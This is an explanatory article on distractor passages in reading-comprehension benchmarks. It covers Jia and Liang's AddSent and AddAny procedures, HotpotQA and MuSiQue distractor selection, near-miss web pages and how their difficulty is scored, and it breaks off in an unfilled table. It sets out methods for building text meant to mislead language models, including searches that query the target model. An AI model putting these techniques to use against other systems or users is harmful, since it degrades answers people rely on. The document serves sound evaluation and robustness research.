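# Distractor passages for reading-comprehension benchmarks: how they are built to mislead models and how their difficulty is measured

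## What a distractor passage is and what it is meant to test

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a set of questions, each with a text that contains the answer. A language model receives the question and the text, and a scoring rule compares its answer with a reference answer. A distractor passage is extra text that the benchmark's builder adds to the text the model receives. It does not support the correct answer, though it usually looks as if it might.

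Benchmark builders add distractor passages for two reasons. First, a model may find the right answer in a short, clean passage without reading closely. Second, models in practical use seldom get clean passages. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, a search system collects documents and places them in the model's prompt, including some that are related to the question but don't answer it.

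*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives an example based on a Super Bowl paragraph from *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. In the paragraph, Peyton Manning is the oldest quarterback to have played in a Super Bowl, at 39, breaking the record of John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The task is to name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. BiDAF Ensemble, a strong system at the time, answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the same system answered Jeff Dean.

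The new sentence is irrelevant to the question because it is about a different game and its number is a jersey number. Anyone who reads both sentences can see that they don't contradict each other, so John Elway is still the only correct answer.

### Readers, gold passages and scores

The reader is the model that must answer the question. A gold passage contains evidence needed for the correct answer. The Super Bowl item has a single gold passage, but a multi-hop question needs facts from two or more passages. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of about 113,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The paper gives a simple example: when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born? One passage identifies the singer as Thom Yorke, and another gives his date of birth.

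Two scores run through the older work, and *SQuAD* defines both. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the reader answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Scoring ignores "the", which leaves four words, two of which match the reference. Precision is therefore 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is about 0.67, while exact match is 0. If there are several reference answers, the best F1 counts. Answering "Jeff Dean" when the reference is "John Elway" gets 0 on both F1 and exact match.

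Scoring by word overlap suits models that copy a phrase out of the text, as those of 2017 did. Current models use their own words, and string matching often misjudges their answers. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested a lenient rule that accepts any response containing the reference string. On HotpotQA questions, the rule still rejected 36 correct answers out of 200, for reasons as slight as "three" instead of "3". Many benchmark builders now have a second language model judge whether the answer is right. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), a test on long documents, uses the judge's verdict as its main score and exact match and F1 as secondary scores. A ten-point fall in F1 reported in 2017 therefore measures something different from a ten-point fall in judged accuracy reported in 2026.

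### Four kinds of added text

Researchers use "distractor", "noise" and "irrelevant context" loosely, which causes confusion because the terms cover at least four kinds of text. All four can appear alongside the Elway paragraph.

| Added text | Example | Offers a wrong answer? | Agrees with the gold passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | A paragraph about bonobo apes | Only by accident | Yes, barring accidents |
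| Related passage without an answer | A paragraph on what quarterbacks do that names no player | No | Yes |
| Out-of-scope passage | Jeff Dean's jersey number in Champ Bowl XXXIV | Yes | Yes |
| Contradicting passage | A claim that Jeff Dean was the quarterback aged 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII | Yes | No |

A random passage is one that the builder samples without regard to the question. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) drew theirs from about 21 million pieces of Wikipedia and reported that, surprisingly, random passages raised accuracy by up to 35%. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced this result under the original conditions, which included a limit of 15 tokens (word pieces) on the answer. With newer models, other prompts and a limit of 100 tokens, the benefit weakened or disappeared. Random passages can also hurt performance.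 *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found that one random document lowered the model Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score over eleven tasks by 9%. Random passages are therefore best treated as a baseline that each study has to measure for itself.

The literature mostly does not distinguish related passages without an answer from out-of-scope passages. Cuconasu and colleagues define distracting documents as the highest-ranking search results that do not contain the answer. Their example is a question about the color of Napoleon's horse and a passage on the color of Joséphine's horse. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) has a category for passages on a related topic without the answer, and its example pairs a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth with a passage giving the date of birth of his son Robert. Both passages answer a different question,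 so they give the reader a color or a date to copy. The specific wrong answer that a distractor supports is its lure. A passage on Napoleon's cavalry that mentions no colors would share the topic but have no such lure.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, draw the line between out-of-scope and contradicting text exactly. They treat a passage as a pair: a scope (which entity, time or place it is about) and a value. Let s be the scope of the question and y the correct value. Let s′ be a scope that differs from s in one respect, and ℓ the value there. Then:

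- gold passage: ⟨s, y⟩
- out-of-scope passage: ⟨s′, ℓ⟩
- contradicting passage: ⟨s, ℓ⟩

For a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, the out-of-scope passage correctly states the wage for January 1, 2016, while the contradicting passage presents that 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Both passages contain the same lure, but only the contradicting one conflicts with the gold passage. When the gold passage was also present, six open-weight models chose the lure in 21.0% of cases with contradicting passages and 0.9% with out-of-scope passages.

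A distractor passage does not have to be true for the item to be sound. The out-of-scope passages in this dataset are all true, but the Jeff Dean sentence is made up, and the reference answer is still correct because the sentence is not about Super Bowl XXXIII.

Researchers still use "distractor" for text that contradicts the correct answer. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a language model to write realistic, authoritative-looking documents that give a plausible wrong answer to the test question. A model that repeats this answer has relied on a false document, which is a different failure from answering about the wrong subject, such as Joséphine's horse instead of Napoleon's.

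In retrieval research, a "hard negative" is an irrelevant passage that a search system scores as relevant. A hard distractor is a passage that a builder chose or wrote because it is likely to draw a wrong answer from the reader. Amiraz and colleagues likewise define a hard negative relative to the ranking system and a distracting passage relative to the answering model. Some benchmark papers use "hard negative" for both. Luo and colleagues use it for real documents that share the source's topic and vocabulary but lack the answer. These lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by three to four points compared with random documents of similar length. Lee and colleagues use it for text that a language model generated from the question. On the multi-hop set MuSiQue, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.3 with no added text, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a generated hard negative. The models and tasks differ,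 so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

In exam writing, "distractor" also means a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, as in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025). A distractor passage is instead part of the context, so it can mislead readers but they can't pick it as an answer. Wang and colleagues use both distractor passages and wrong options in their items. Each item has five options: the correct answer, the lure, two other wrong values and "Insufficient information". Wang and colleagues call only the two other wrong values distractors, and they keep those values out of every passage.

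### Why added text exposes weak reading

A correct answer is poor evidence of how the reader reached it. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a rule that needs very little understanding, which is to choose a phrase of the type the question calls for that appears close to the question's words. Its example is a question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The text first mentions building activity in palaces and churches, then lists several buildings with dates. Because "when" calls for a time, a reader can choose the dates beside the church's name, 1688–1692, and be correct without connecting the list to the building activity.

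This rule could explain much of a good score, at least in 2017. When Weissenborn and colleagues gave a plain neural network an extra input marking which words of the text also occurred in the question, its F1 on *SQuAD* rose from 58.2 to 71.8. They then inspected the answers of their finished system, FastQA, by hand. The rule covered about 44 of 50 correct answers, and about 35 of 55 errors came directly from applying it. Such errors are useful to a test builder because they show where a reasoning shortcut, meaning a cue that leads to the answer without the intended reasoning, predictably fails. The test builder can then add text to create such a place on purpose.

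The context can also make the shortcut work. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, discuss a question about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, then find the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. The reader gets ten paragraphs, eight of them distractors, but only one of the ten is about an animal, so the reader can go straight to that paragraph and ignore the reserve.

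Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions of this linked kind by hand and found 35 that could be solved in one step because the distractors were weak, mostly because they offered no rival answer of the right type. A model that read each paragraph separately, and so could not combine them, scored 67.08 F1, close to the best systems of the day. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting with the question word, the model still scored 52.13. Whether a question requires several steps therefore depends on the passages around it as well as on its wording. The eight distractors for the bonobo question did little to prevent a one-step answer, but a single paragraph about another animal with a former name would have prevented it.

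Jia and Liang call the underlying fault overstability, meaning that a model treats sentences as equivalent when they share most of their words but differ in meaning. For example, an overstable model doesn't distinguish "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" from "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", although they describe different events. Jia and Liang contrast this with the oversensitivity behind adversarial images, where a classifier changes its label because an attacker has added noise too faint for a person to notice.

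The errors support this diagnosis. Added sentences cut the average F1 of sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4, and for the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. If the extra text had only disrupted the systems in some general way, more of the wrong answers should have come from the rest of the paragraph.

*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) treats oversensitivity to harmless rewording as a second weakness of the models that distractors mislead. Distractor passages do not test for this weakness, so a model that ignores every distractor may still fail on a paraphrase.

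### Adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang also supplied the formal frame. An adversary A is a procedure that takes a passage p, a question q and an answer a, and returns a new triple (p′, q′, a′). It may also consult the reader f. Let v be the reader's score on one item (F1, in their case) and D the test set. Ordinary accuracy is the mean score on the original triples, and adversarial accuracy is the mean score on the new ones:

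Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f)

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

If a reader scores 1, 1 and 0.67 on three items, its accuracy is 0.89. If the second score drops to 0 after the alteration, its adversarial accuracy is 0.56.

A model's score on the altered items is meaningful only if each new item is valid and close to the original. An item is valid if a person would judge a′ to be the correct answer to question q′ given passage p′. When the adversary only appends a sentence s to the passage, the new triple is (p + s, q, a), which is valid as long as s does not contradict the answer. The added sentence can therefore be out of scope, but one that contradicts the answer makes the item invalid even if it fools the model.

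Jia and Liang did not define precisely how close an altered example must be to the original. An example with one extra sentence is close by any standard, but Luo and colleagues add up to four documents of 10 to 40 pages each, and Gao and colleagues fill contexts of 128,000 tokens. At that size, length alone may lower scores, so such studies need random passages of matching length for comparison.

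An adversary that uses the optional argument f, the reader, produces a different version of the test for each reader. This helps show how badly a given reader can fail, but it makes readers hard to rank against one another, so a benchmark for general use needs one fixed set of altered items.

The builder first collects candidate text by searching real documents, editing sentences by rule or using a language model. A discriminator, a classifier trained to tell correct or human-written text from generated alternatives, can then remove candidates that are too easy to reject. Next, the builder checks that the reference answer is still the only correct one and measures how much harder the remaining distractors are than random passages. Finally, the builder assembles the context, deciding how many distractors to include, what share of the text they take up and where to place the gold passage among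 them.

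## Choosing real passages that mislead

The simplest way to find distractor passages is to run the question through a search engine and keep the top-ranked results that are not gold passages. Yang and colleagues did this for HotpotQA's "distractor setting", in which the model gets ten Wikipedia paragraphs in random order. Two are the gold paragraphs that the question was written from, and the other eight come from the search.

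Their search ranked paragraphs by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. In its standard form, the weight of a term t in a paragraph d is

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / n)

where tf(t, d) is how often t occurs in d, N is the number of paragraphs in the collection, and n is the number of paragraphs that contain t. In a collection of five million paragraphs, the log factor is about 0.7 for a word that occurs in half of them and 11.5 for a word that occurs in only fifty. A paragraph ranks high if it shares many heavily weighted terms with the question. Yang and colleagues used a version that also counts pairs of adjacent words as terms.

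The question about the bonobo's former name, for which Min and colleagues print all ten paragraphs, shows what such a search returns. The question mentions the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, and the search matched words in that name. All eight distractors contain the phrase "Réserve naturelle", but neither gold paragraph does. The distractors describe nature reserves in France and the Caribbean, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a French commune known for its fossils, and a few small islands. One mentions goats, but none mentions an animal with a former name, so none offers a plausible alternative to the correct answer, "pygmy chimpanzee".

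Distractors of this kind had a modest effect even in 2018. The baseline system of Yang and colleagues scored 63.58 F1 when given only the gold paragraphs and 58.28 when given all ten. *StratRAG* (2026), which reuses HotpotQA's paragraphs for a retrieval test, had to remove a "non-trivial number" of distractors that contained no sentences.

Word overlap can also give the answer away. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, discuss a HotpotQA question that asks which city is home to the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The reader should first learn that the company is the Oberoi Group, but one sentence says that the Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, which repeats so much of the question that a reader can skip the first step. A model that scored every sentence separately picked one containing the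 answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Chen and Durrett note that this somewhat overstates what such a model can do, since a few of those sentences contain several plausible answers. A paragraph on another hotel company's head office would have made the Oberoi question harder, but a search on the question's words isn't designed to find one.

The opposite problem is a search result that contains the correct answer and so is not a distractor. To avoid this, *WebQA* (2021) collected Wikipedia passages containing noun phrases from the question, then kept those with the highest word overlap that did not mention the answer. Benchmark builders can also steer the search away from the answer or rerank its results with a second model.

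### Letting a reader pick the distractors

Min and colleagues tried to fix HotpotQA's distractors by using a model to choose them. The model, their one-paragraph reader, was built on BERT, a 2018 language model, and had scored 67.08 F1 on the original distractors. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It took its final answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

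The 100 questions that Min and colleagues sorted by hand were all "bridge" questions, the kind in which one passage leads to the next. The full breakdown was:

- 27 needed several hops. One asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, and the distractors mention other universities.
- 35 had weak distractors. One asks what government position an actress from the film *Kiss and Tell* held, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any.
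- 26 contained redundant conditions. One describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures at length, but the company had a single founder, so the reader can ignore the description.
- 8 asked for a single fact that one sentence supplies.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Better distractors could help with only the 35 questions. The 34 in the next two groups, about a third of the sample, can be answered in one hop whatever distractors surround them. People took the same shortcuts when graduate students answered 200 bridge questions, scoring 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when Min and colleagues withheld the gold paragraph that did not contain the answer.

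For the repair, Min and colleagues retrieved the 50 best paragraphs by TF-IDF for each question and gave each one to the reader separately. They kept the eight with the lowest no-answer scores, meaning the eight that the reader most strongly believed to contain the answer. Only 9.82% of these overlapped with the original distractors. In a second version, they first reduced the 50 to paragraphs about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as a person, so that type alone would no longer identify the answer. (Adversarial filtering is a related method, in which a trained discriminator does the choosing.)

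They then repeated the selection on the training questions and trained the reader again. The F1 scores were:

| Distractors in the test | Reader trained on original distractors | Reader trained on reader-chosen distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Reader-chosen | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Reader-chosen, matching type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The distractors appear to work in the first column, where eight well-chosen paragraphs lowered the score by 20 points and type matching lowered it by another six. They also seem to have lowered it more than a much larger number of paragraphs did, since the reader still scored 53.12 when given the gold paragraphs and 500 others retrieved by TF-IDF. That comparison is rough, because Min and colleagues had given the reader extra training for its tests on retrieved paragraphs.

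The second column shows that retraining recovered about two thirds of the loss in both versions, although the reader still saw one paragraph at a time and could not have learned to combine paragraphs. For the retrained reader, the reader-chosen distractors were no harder than the original ones (60.10 against 59.12). Most of the 20-point drop therefore came from a mismatch between the training and test distractors, not from questions that had begun to require several hops.

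A second reason to discount the drop is that Min and colleagues tested the same reader they had used to pick the distractors, so it faced paragraphs that had already misled it. A different reader with the same training might have shown a smaller drop. They did not test one, so their results cannot separate this effect from the effect of unfamiliar distractors.

The difficulty of a set of distractors therefore depends partly on what the reader has seen before. Language models in 2026 are often tested on a benchmark without having trained on its training set, so the first column is closer to their situation. But developers can train them on similar passages, and then the second column is the better guide. Before claiming that a test requires multi-hop reasoning, a builder should take a reader incapable of such reasoning, train it on the same kind of distractors, and show that it still fails.

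### Borrowing gold passages from other questions

Later builders also matched distractors by entity type, but did not use a reader model to select them. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which retrieves 50 paragraphs by TF-IDF and uses the entity types of the gold paragraphs to choose the best eight (six when the question has four gold paragraphs). A single-paragraph reader model scored 55.9 F1 on this dataset, compared with 64.6 for the same kind of model on HotpotQA. The distractors may not be responsible for the whole gap, because the questions also differ in that a program generated those in 2WikiMultiHopQA from templates.

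Matching the type left another cue in place. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) trained a model to identify the gold paragraphs without seeing the question, which should be impossible. The model scored 67.6 F1 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The gold paragraphs therefore differed in some way from the search results around them, and a model that detects this difference can discard most distractors without considering the question.

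Trivedi and colleagues address this in their own dataset, MuSiQue, through their choice of both distractors and questions. They build each question by chaining simple ones from existing datasets. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" combines three questions: where Billy Giles died (Belfast), what part of the United Kingdom Belfast is in (Northern Ireland), and what currency Northern Ireland uses (the pound sterling).

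Before accepting a link in such a chain, they test whether the later question depends on the earlier answer. They delete that answer from the later question, which here would leave something like "What is the unit of currency in ___?" They then combine the gold paragraph with nine distractors retrieved with the incomplete question. If trained reader models can still find the answer, the distractors are too weak, and the link is rejected. A question passes if the models' mean F1 is at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 when they also fail to identify the gold paragraph reliably. Only 26.5% of the later questions passed.

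Each remaining question has a context of 20 paragraphs. The search for distractors uses the whole chain of simple questions as its query, with all the intermediate answers removed. If "Northern Ireland" stayed in the query, the search would favor more paragraphs about Northern Ireland. Without it, paragraphs about the currencies of other places can rank high, and these supply the rival answers that HotpotQA's bonobo question lacked.

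The search also covers only paragraphs that are gold for some other simple question in the collection, not all of Wikipedia. A distractor for one item may therefore be a gold passage for another, so a model cannot learn to always ignore paragraphs of a certain kind. With 20 paragraphs from this pool, the model without the question scored 0.0 at finding the gold paragraphs. When Trivedi and colleagues drew the distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, it scored 66.4, about the same as on HotpotQA.

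The restricted pool also lowered answer F1 from 41.7 to 32.0 for a reader given one paragraph, and from 50.3 to 42.3 for a reader given all the paragraphs. Filtering the questions had a larger effect. Without the test for dependent links, the one-paragraph reader scored 59.2, although a model had to write the questions for that comparison. A one-paragraph reader scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 32.0 with the restricted pool.

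These results are firmer evidence than the first column of the table above, because Trivedi and colleagues trained their readers on each dataset before testing them. Even after training, the shortcut was much less useful on MuSiQue. People also scored somewhat lower on MuSiQue (78.0 F1) than on HotpotQA (84.5 F1), but their drop was far smaller than the one-paragraph reader's.

All three datasets remain in use. *ConRAG* (2026), a method for answering multi-hop questions, uses MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA with their original distractors.

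### Searching the web for a near miss

Searching by topic alone tends to find related text that doesn't offer a plausible wrong answer. Luo and colleagues searched for whole documents on the same subject as the source, and for some types of document they required a TF-IDF similarity between about 0.30 and 0.85. The upper limit keeps out near-copies, which could contain the answer. They then had a model try to answer the question from each candidate's title and abstract, and removed any candidate that led it to the correct answer. The procedure doesn't require a document to support a wrong answer, which may partly explain why their hard distractors did only slightly more harm than random ones.

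Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, make the rival answer a condition. Their benchmark has 144 questions about facts that change, such as records and rankings. For each question they look for up to 20 older pages that give a previous answer and up to 10 pages that answer a slightly different question. The search for the second kind works as follows:

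1. A model with web search, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the question and the reference answer. It changes one requirement of the question, such as the year, the place, the metric or the role.
2. The model searches for real pages that answer the changed question. Each page must explicitly state an answer of the same type as the reference answer but different from it.
3. A program fetches the page itself, so that the distractor is a continuous extract from it and not a search engine's summary.
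4. A second model, GPT-5.4, reads the extract. It rejects the page if the text answers the original question or supports the reference answer. It also checks that the text really states the competing answer and that a reader who overlooked the changed requirement could plausibly give it.
5. Pages that differ in exactly one requirement take priority. If there are too few, looser matches fill some of the gaps.

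One of their examples concerns the record for Album of the Year wins. An older page lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four wins, while a page from 2026 lists Taylor Swift as having the most wins among artists. Both statements can be true, but neither answers a question about the current record among everyone eligible. These are out-of-scope passages, in the previous section's terms, that already existed on the web.

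Hu and colleagues prefer near-miss pages that are newer than the gold page. They found that in two earlier benchmarks on changing facts, nearly all distractors were older than the gold documents, so a reader could succeed by trusting the newest document. The bonobo example has the same problem, except that the animal gives away the answer instead of the date. To avoid this, a builder has to check whether the distractors share a trait that the gold passage lacks.

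The older pages alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 70.8% to 64.6%, and a mixture of older and near-miss pages lowered it to 55.6%. The extra drop of nine points is statistically significant, but with so few questions the plausible range is about 1 to 17 points. Switching from older pages to the mixture lowered accuracy less for the other two models, by about five points for GLM-4.7-Flash and two for Qwen3.8-27B. Near misses are therefore a useful addition to outdated pages, though how useful depends on the model.

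### Real passages or written ones

Real passages have the advantage of being written by people for their own purposes. They have the tables, digressions and uneven detail of text that a search system would return, and no traces of having been generated to deceive. If they are accurate, they also do not contradict the gold passage, so the model being tested can in principle reconcile all the passages it is given.

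A suitable page may not exist, however. Hu and colleagues wanted 20 distractors per question, a mixture of older and near-miss pages, but averaged only about 14 to 16, depending on the source dataset. Their questions cover sports, finance and politics, and the web has plenty of text on all three. For a small company or an obscure local official, there may be no page that differs in only one requirement. The builder then has to accept looser matches, which probably mislead less, or have fewer distractors for some questions than for others.

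A better search is more likely to return a page that contains the answer. A string check like WebQA's catches only explicit mentions, and a model that reads only a title and an abstract can miss an answer deep in the document. The full-text check by Hu and colleagues is stricter but still depends on a model's judgment. Two people reviewed 30 of Hu and colleagues' questions and found none in which the distractors, including the altered and invented ones, kept them from identifying the correct answer. That is reassuring, but the sample is small.

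Real pages also differ from the gold page in many ways. If a reader chooses the wrong one, the cause could be the rival answer, the date, the site's reputation or clearer writing. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the date by swapping the dates of gold and outdated documents without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points, so readers had avoided outdated pages partly because of the date label.

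A builder who writes passages can change one detail while holding the rest constant, and can produce as many as the test needs. Written passages also tend to lower scores more than real ones do. When Hu and colleagues replaced about half of the real distractors with republished pages (old pages under new dates) and fabricated ones (gold pages with a false answer edited in), GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 55.6% to 43.1%, even though the suspicious names of the invented source sites were visible. The drop can't be attributed to the passages' origin alone, because the kind of distractor changed too. The altered pages contradict the gold page, while the real ones mostly answer a different question or describe an earlier time.

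## Writing distractors by editing rules

Benchmark builders who can't find a suitable near miss can make one by changing a few words in existing text. Before language models could write usable passages, researchers did this with fixed rules. The sentence about Jeff Dean in the Super Bowl paragraph came from a procedure called AddSent, which Jia and Liang built from word lists, grammar rules and the work of paid editors. AddSent starts from the question, while a later procedure called AddDoc starts from the gold passage.

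### Turning a question into a false lead

Jia and Liang explain AddSent with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The procedure has four steps:

1. A program alters the question, so that a statement built from it will not answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with a nearby word in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words used in similar contexts close together. In the example, "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the item as it was.
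2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each by hand. The correct answer in the example is a proper noun that the program could not classify any further, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. One of them turns "What [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]." The output is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
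4. Five crowdworkers each repair the sentence independently. Three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer, which leaves between zero and five approved sentences.

The finished sentence does not answer the question because it is about a different network and market, and the wrong answer it offers is "Central Park". It still shares "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" with the question, which can mislead a model that relies on matching words.

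The word replacement in the first step is the riskiest part. Words that are close in a vector space can name different things, like ABC and NBC, but they can also mean nearly the same thing. When Jia and Liang checked 100 items on which AddSent had fooled BiDAF Ensemble, they found one in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the new sentence contradicted the correct answer. The crowdworkers had missed it. Another seven sentences had small grammatical errors.

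Of the same 100 items, 75 contained a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date. Some sentences contained more than one change.

Distractors misled models less often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the items on which BiDAF Ensemble stayed correct, but only 11.8% of those on which it failed. A distractor made by changing one word of a long question still shares most of the question's words, but in a short question the change may remove the only word that mattered. Models were also misled less often when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. The two shared a run of four words in 41.5% of BiDAF Ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures. A template like this one is therefore likely to have little effect on short questions and on questions that copy the passage.

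### Choosing which sentence to add

After the fourth step, an item may have several approved sentences. AddSent tries each one on the model being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This takes only a handful of the model's answers and no access to its internals, but it gives each model its own version of the test. AddOneSent, a variant, picks one approved sentence at random, so it can build items without running a model and give every model the same ones.

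AddAny drops grammar altogether. It looks for ten words that, in sequence, do the most damage:

1. It fills the ten positions with random common English words.
2. It takes the positions in random order. For each one, it gathers 20 random common words plus all the words of the question, and tries each candidate in that position.
3. It keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1.
4. It repeats this for up to six rounds, adding four fresh random starting sequences after the third, and stops as soon as the reader's answer has an F1 of 0.

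The expected F1 for a candidate sequence s is

E(s) = Σ P(â | p + s, q) × F1(â, a)

where the sum runs over all the answers â that the reader might give, and P is the probability that the reader assigns to each. Suppose a reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and divides the rest among answers that share no words with it. The expected F1 is 0.60. A new word that lowers this to 0.55 leaves the reader's top answer unchanged, so a search that saw only the top answer would learn nothing from it. With the probabilities, the search can tell that it is moving in the right direction. This is why AddAny needs a reader that reports them, and why it may query that reader thousands of times for one item.

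The resulting sequences are gibberish full of question words. Jia and Liang did nothing to prevent them from contradicting the correct answer, but found no contradictions in 100 cases. They also tried AddCommon, which runs the same search without the question's words.

All the tests used 1,000 questions from SQuAD. Every procedure was tested on four models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of another system, Match-LSTM. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained copies of a model.

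| Added text | What the procedure needs from the reader | Mean F1 of four readers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | A few answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Many queries, with probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Many queries, with probabilities | 6.7 |

AddSent caused the drop from 75.4 to 36.4 F1 mentioned earlier, averaged across all sixteen readers. Under AddOneSent, the same readers average 46.6. About 29 of the 39 points lost therefore come from adding any sentence of this kind, and the other ten from picking the most damaging one for each reader.

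AddCommon is the oddest result in the table. Ten common words, none chosen for a connection to the question, hurt performance almost as much as a sentence written to resemble it. This is better evidence of how brittle the 2017 models were than of how distraction works, and it is a reason not to treat a search against one model as evidence about reading.

### Why people also seemed to do worse

A distractor that misleads people as well as models is a poor test item, so Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers answer each version of the items and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 with AddSent and 89.2 with AddOneSent.

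The 13-point drop under AddSent looks worrying, but most of it comes from the way AddSent picks its sentence. For people, as for models, the AddSent score is the worst result over up to five versions of an item, and a different group of people answered each version. Suppose that a group makes a careless mistake 5% of the time, whatever the text contains. The chance that at least one of five groups makes a mistake is then

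1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

so the error rate more than quadruples even if the added sentences have no effect at all. AddOneSent uses only one version per item and avoids this, which makes its drop of 3.4 points the better estimate.

The errors support this. When people went from a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, against 96.6% for the four models. A fixed model also doesn't make careless mistakes as people do, because it always gives the same answer to the same text. Comparing the human and model drops under AddSent therefore understates the difference between them. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison, with drops of 3.4 points for people and about 29 for the sixteen models.

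### Whether a sentence that fools one reader fools another

The added text in a fixed test has to mislead models that the test's builder never tried. Jia and Liang checked this by running each of the four models on the items chosen to mislead the other three.

AddSent's sentences also misled models they were not chosen against. BiDAF Ensemble scored 34.2 on the sentences chosen against it and between 37.4 and 39.1 on those chosen against the other models, all well below its 46.9 on randomly chosen sentences. A sentence that misled one model was thus more likely than average to mislead another, so a benchmark builder could reasonably select sentences against a few models and then keep the set fixed.

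AddAny's sequences lost most of their effect on readers they were not built against. BiDAF Ensemble, which scores 80.0 on clean text, scored 2.7 on sequences built against it, 46.4 on those built against the single BiDAF model, and 54.8 and 60.9 on those built against the two Match-LSTM readers. The last three scores are still well below 80.0, but frozen AddAny items would be a much easier test for other readers than the headline figure of 6.7 suggests.

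### What a reader learns from the rules

If AddSent shows that a model matches words without regard to their meaning, training on AddSent items should correct the fault. Jia and Liang tested this by training the single BiDAF model from scratch on the original training items and AddSent items together. Crowdsourcing for the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used the raw output of AddSent's first three steps.

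After the extra training, F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and the score on the original questions hardly changed (75.8 before, 75.1 after). A modified test, AddSentMod, put the extra sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used a different list of fake answers, so that "Charles Babbage" replaced "Jeff Dean" for every question about a person. On AddSentMod, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the model without the extra training.

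Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from patterns in the altered training paragraphs rather than from better reading. Their last sentence was always false, and the fake answer for a person was always Jeff Dean. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

AddSentMod changed the position and the fake answers together, so it could not show which mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two. They used a stronger reader, a version of BiDAF with better word representations, and wrote a modified procedure called AddSentDiverse. It inserts the sentence at a random point in the paragraph and draws each fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type. Altered items made up 20% of the training data. The F1 scores were:

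| Training data | No added sentence | Added at the end | At the start | At a random point | At the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
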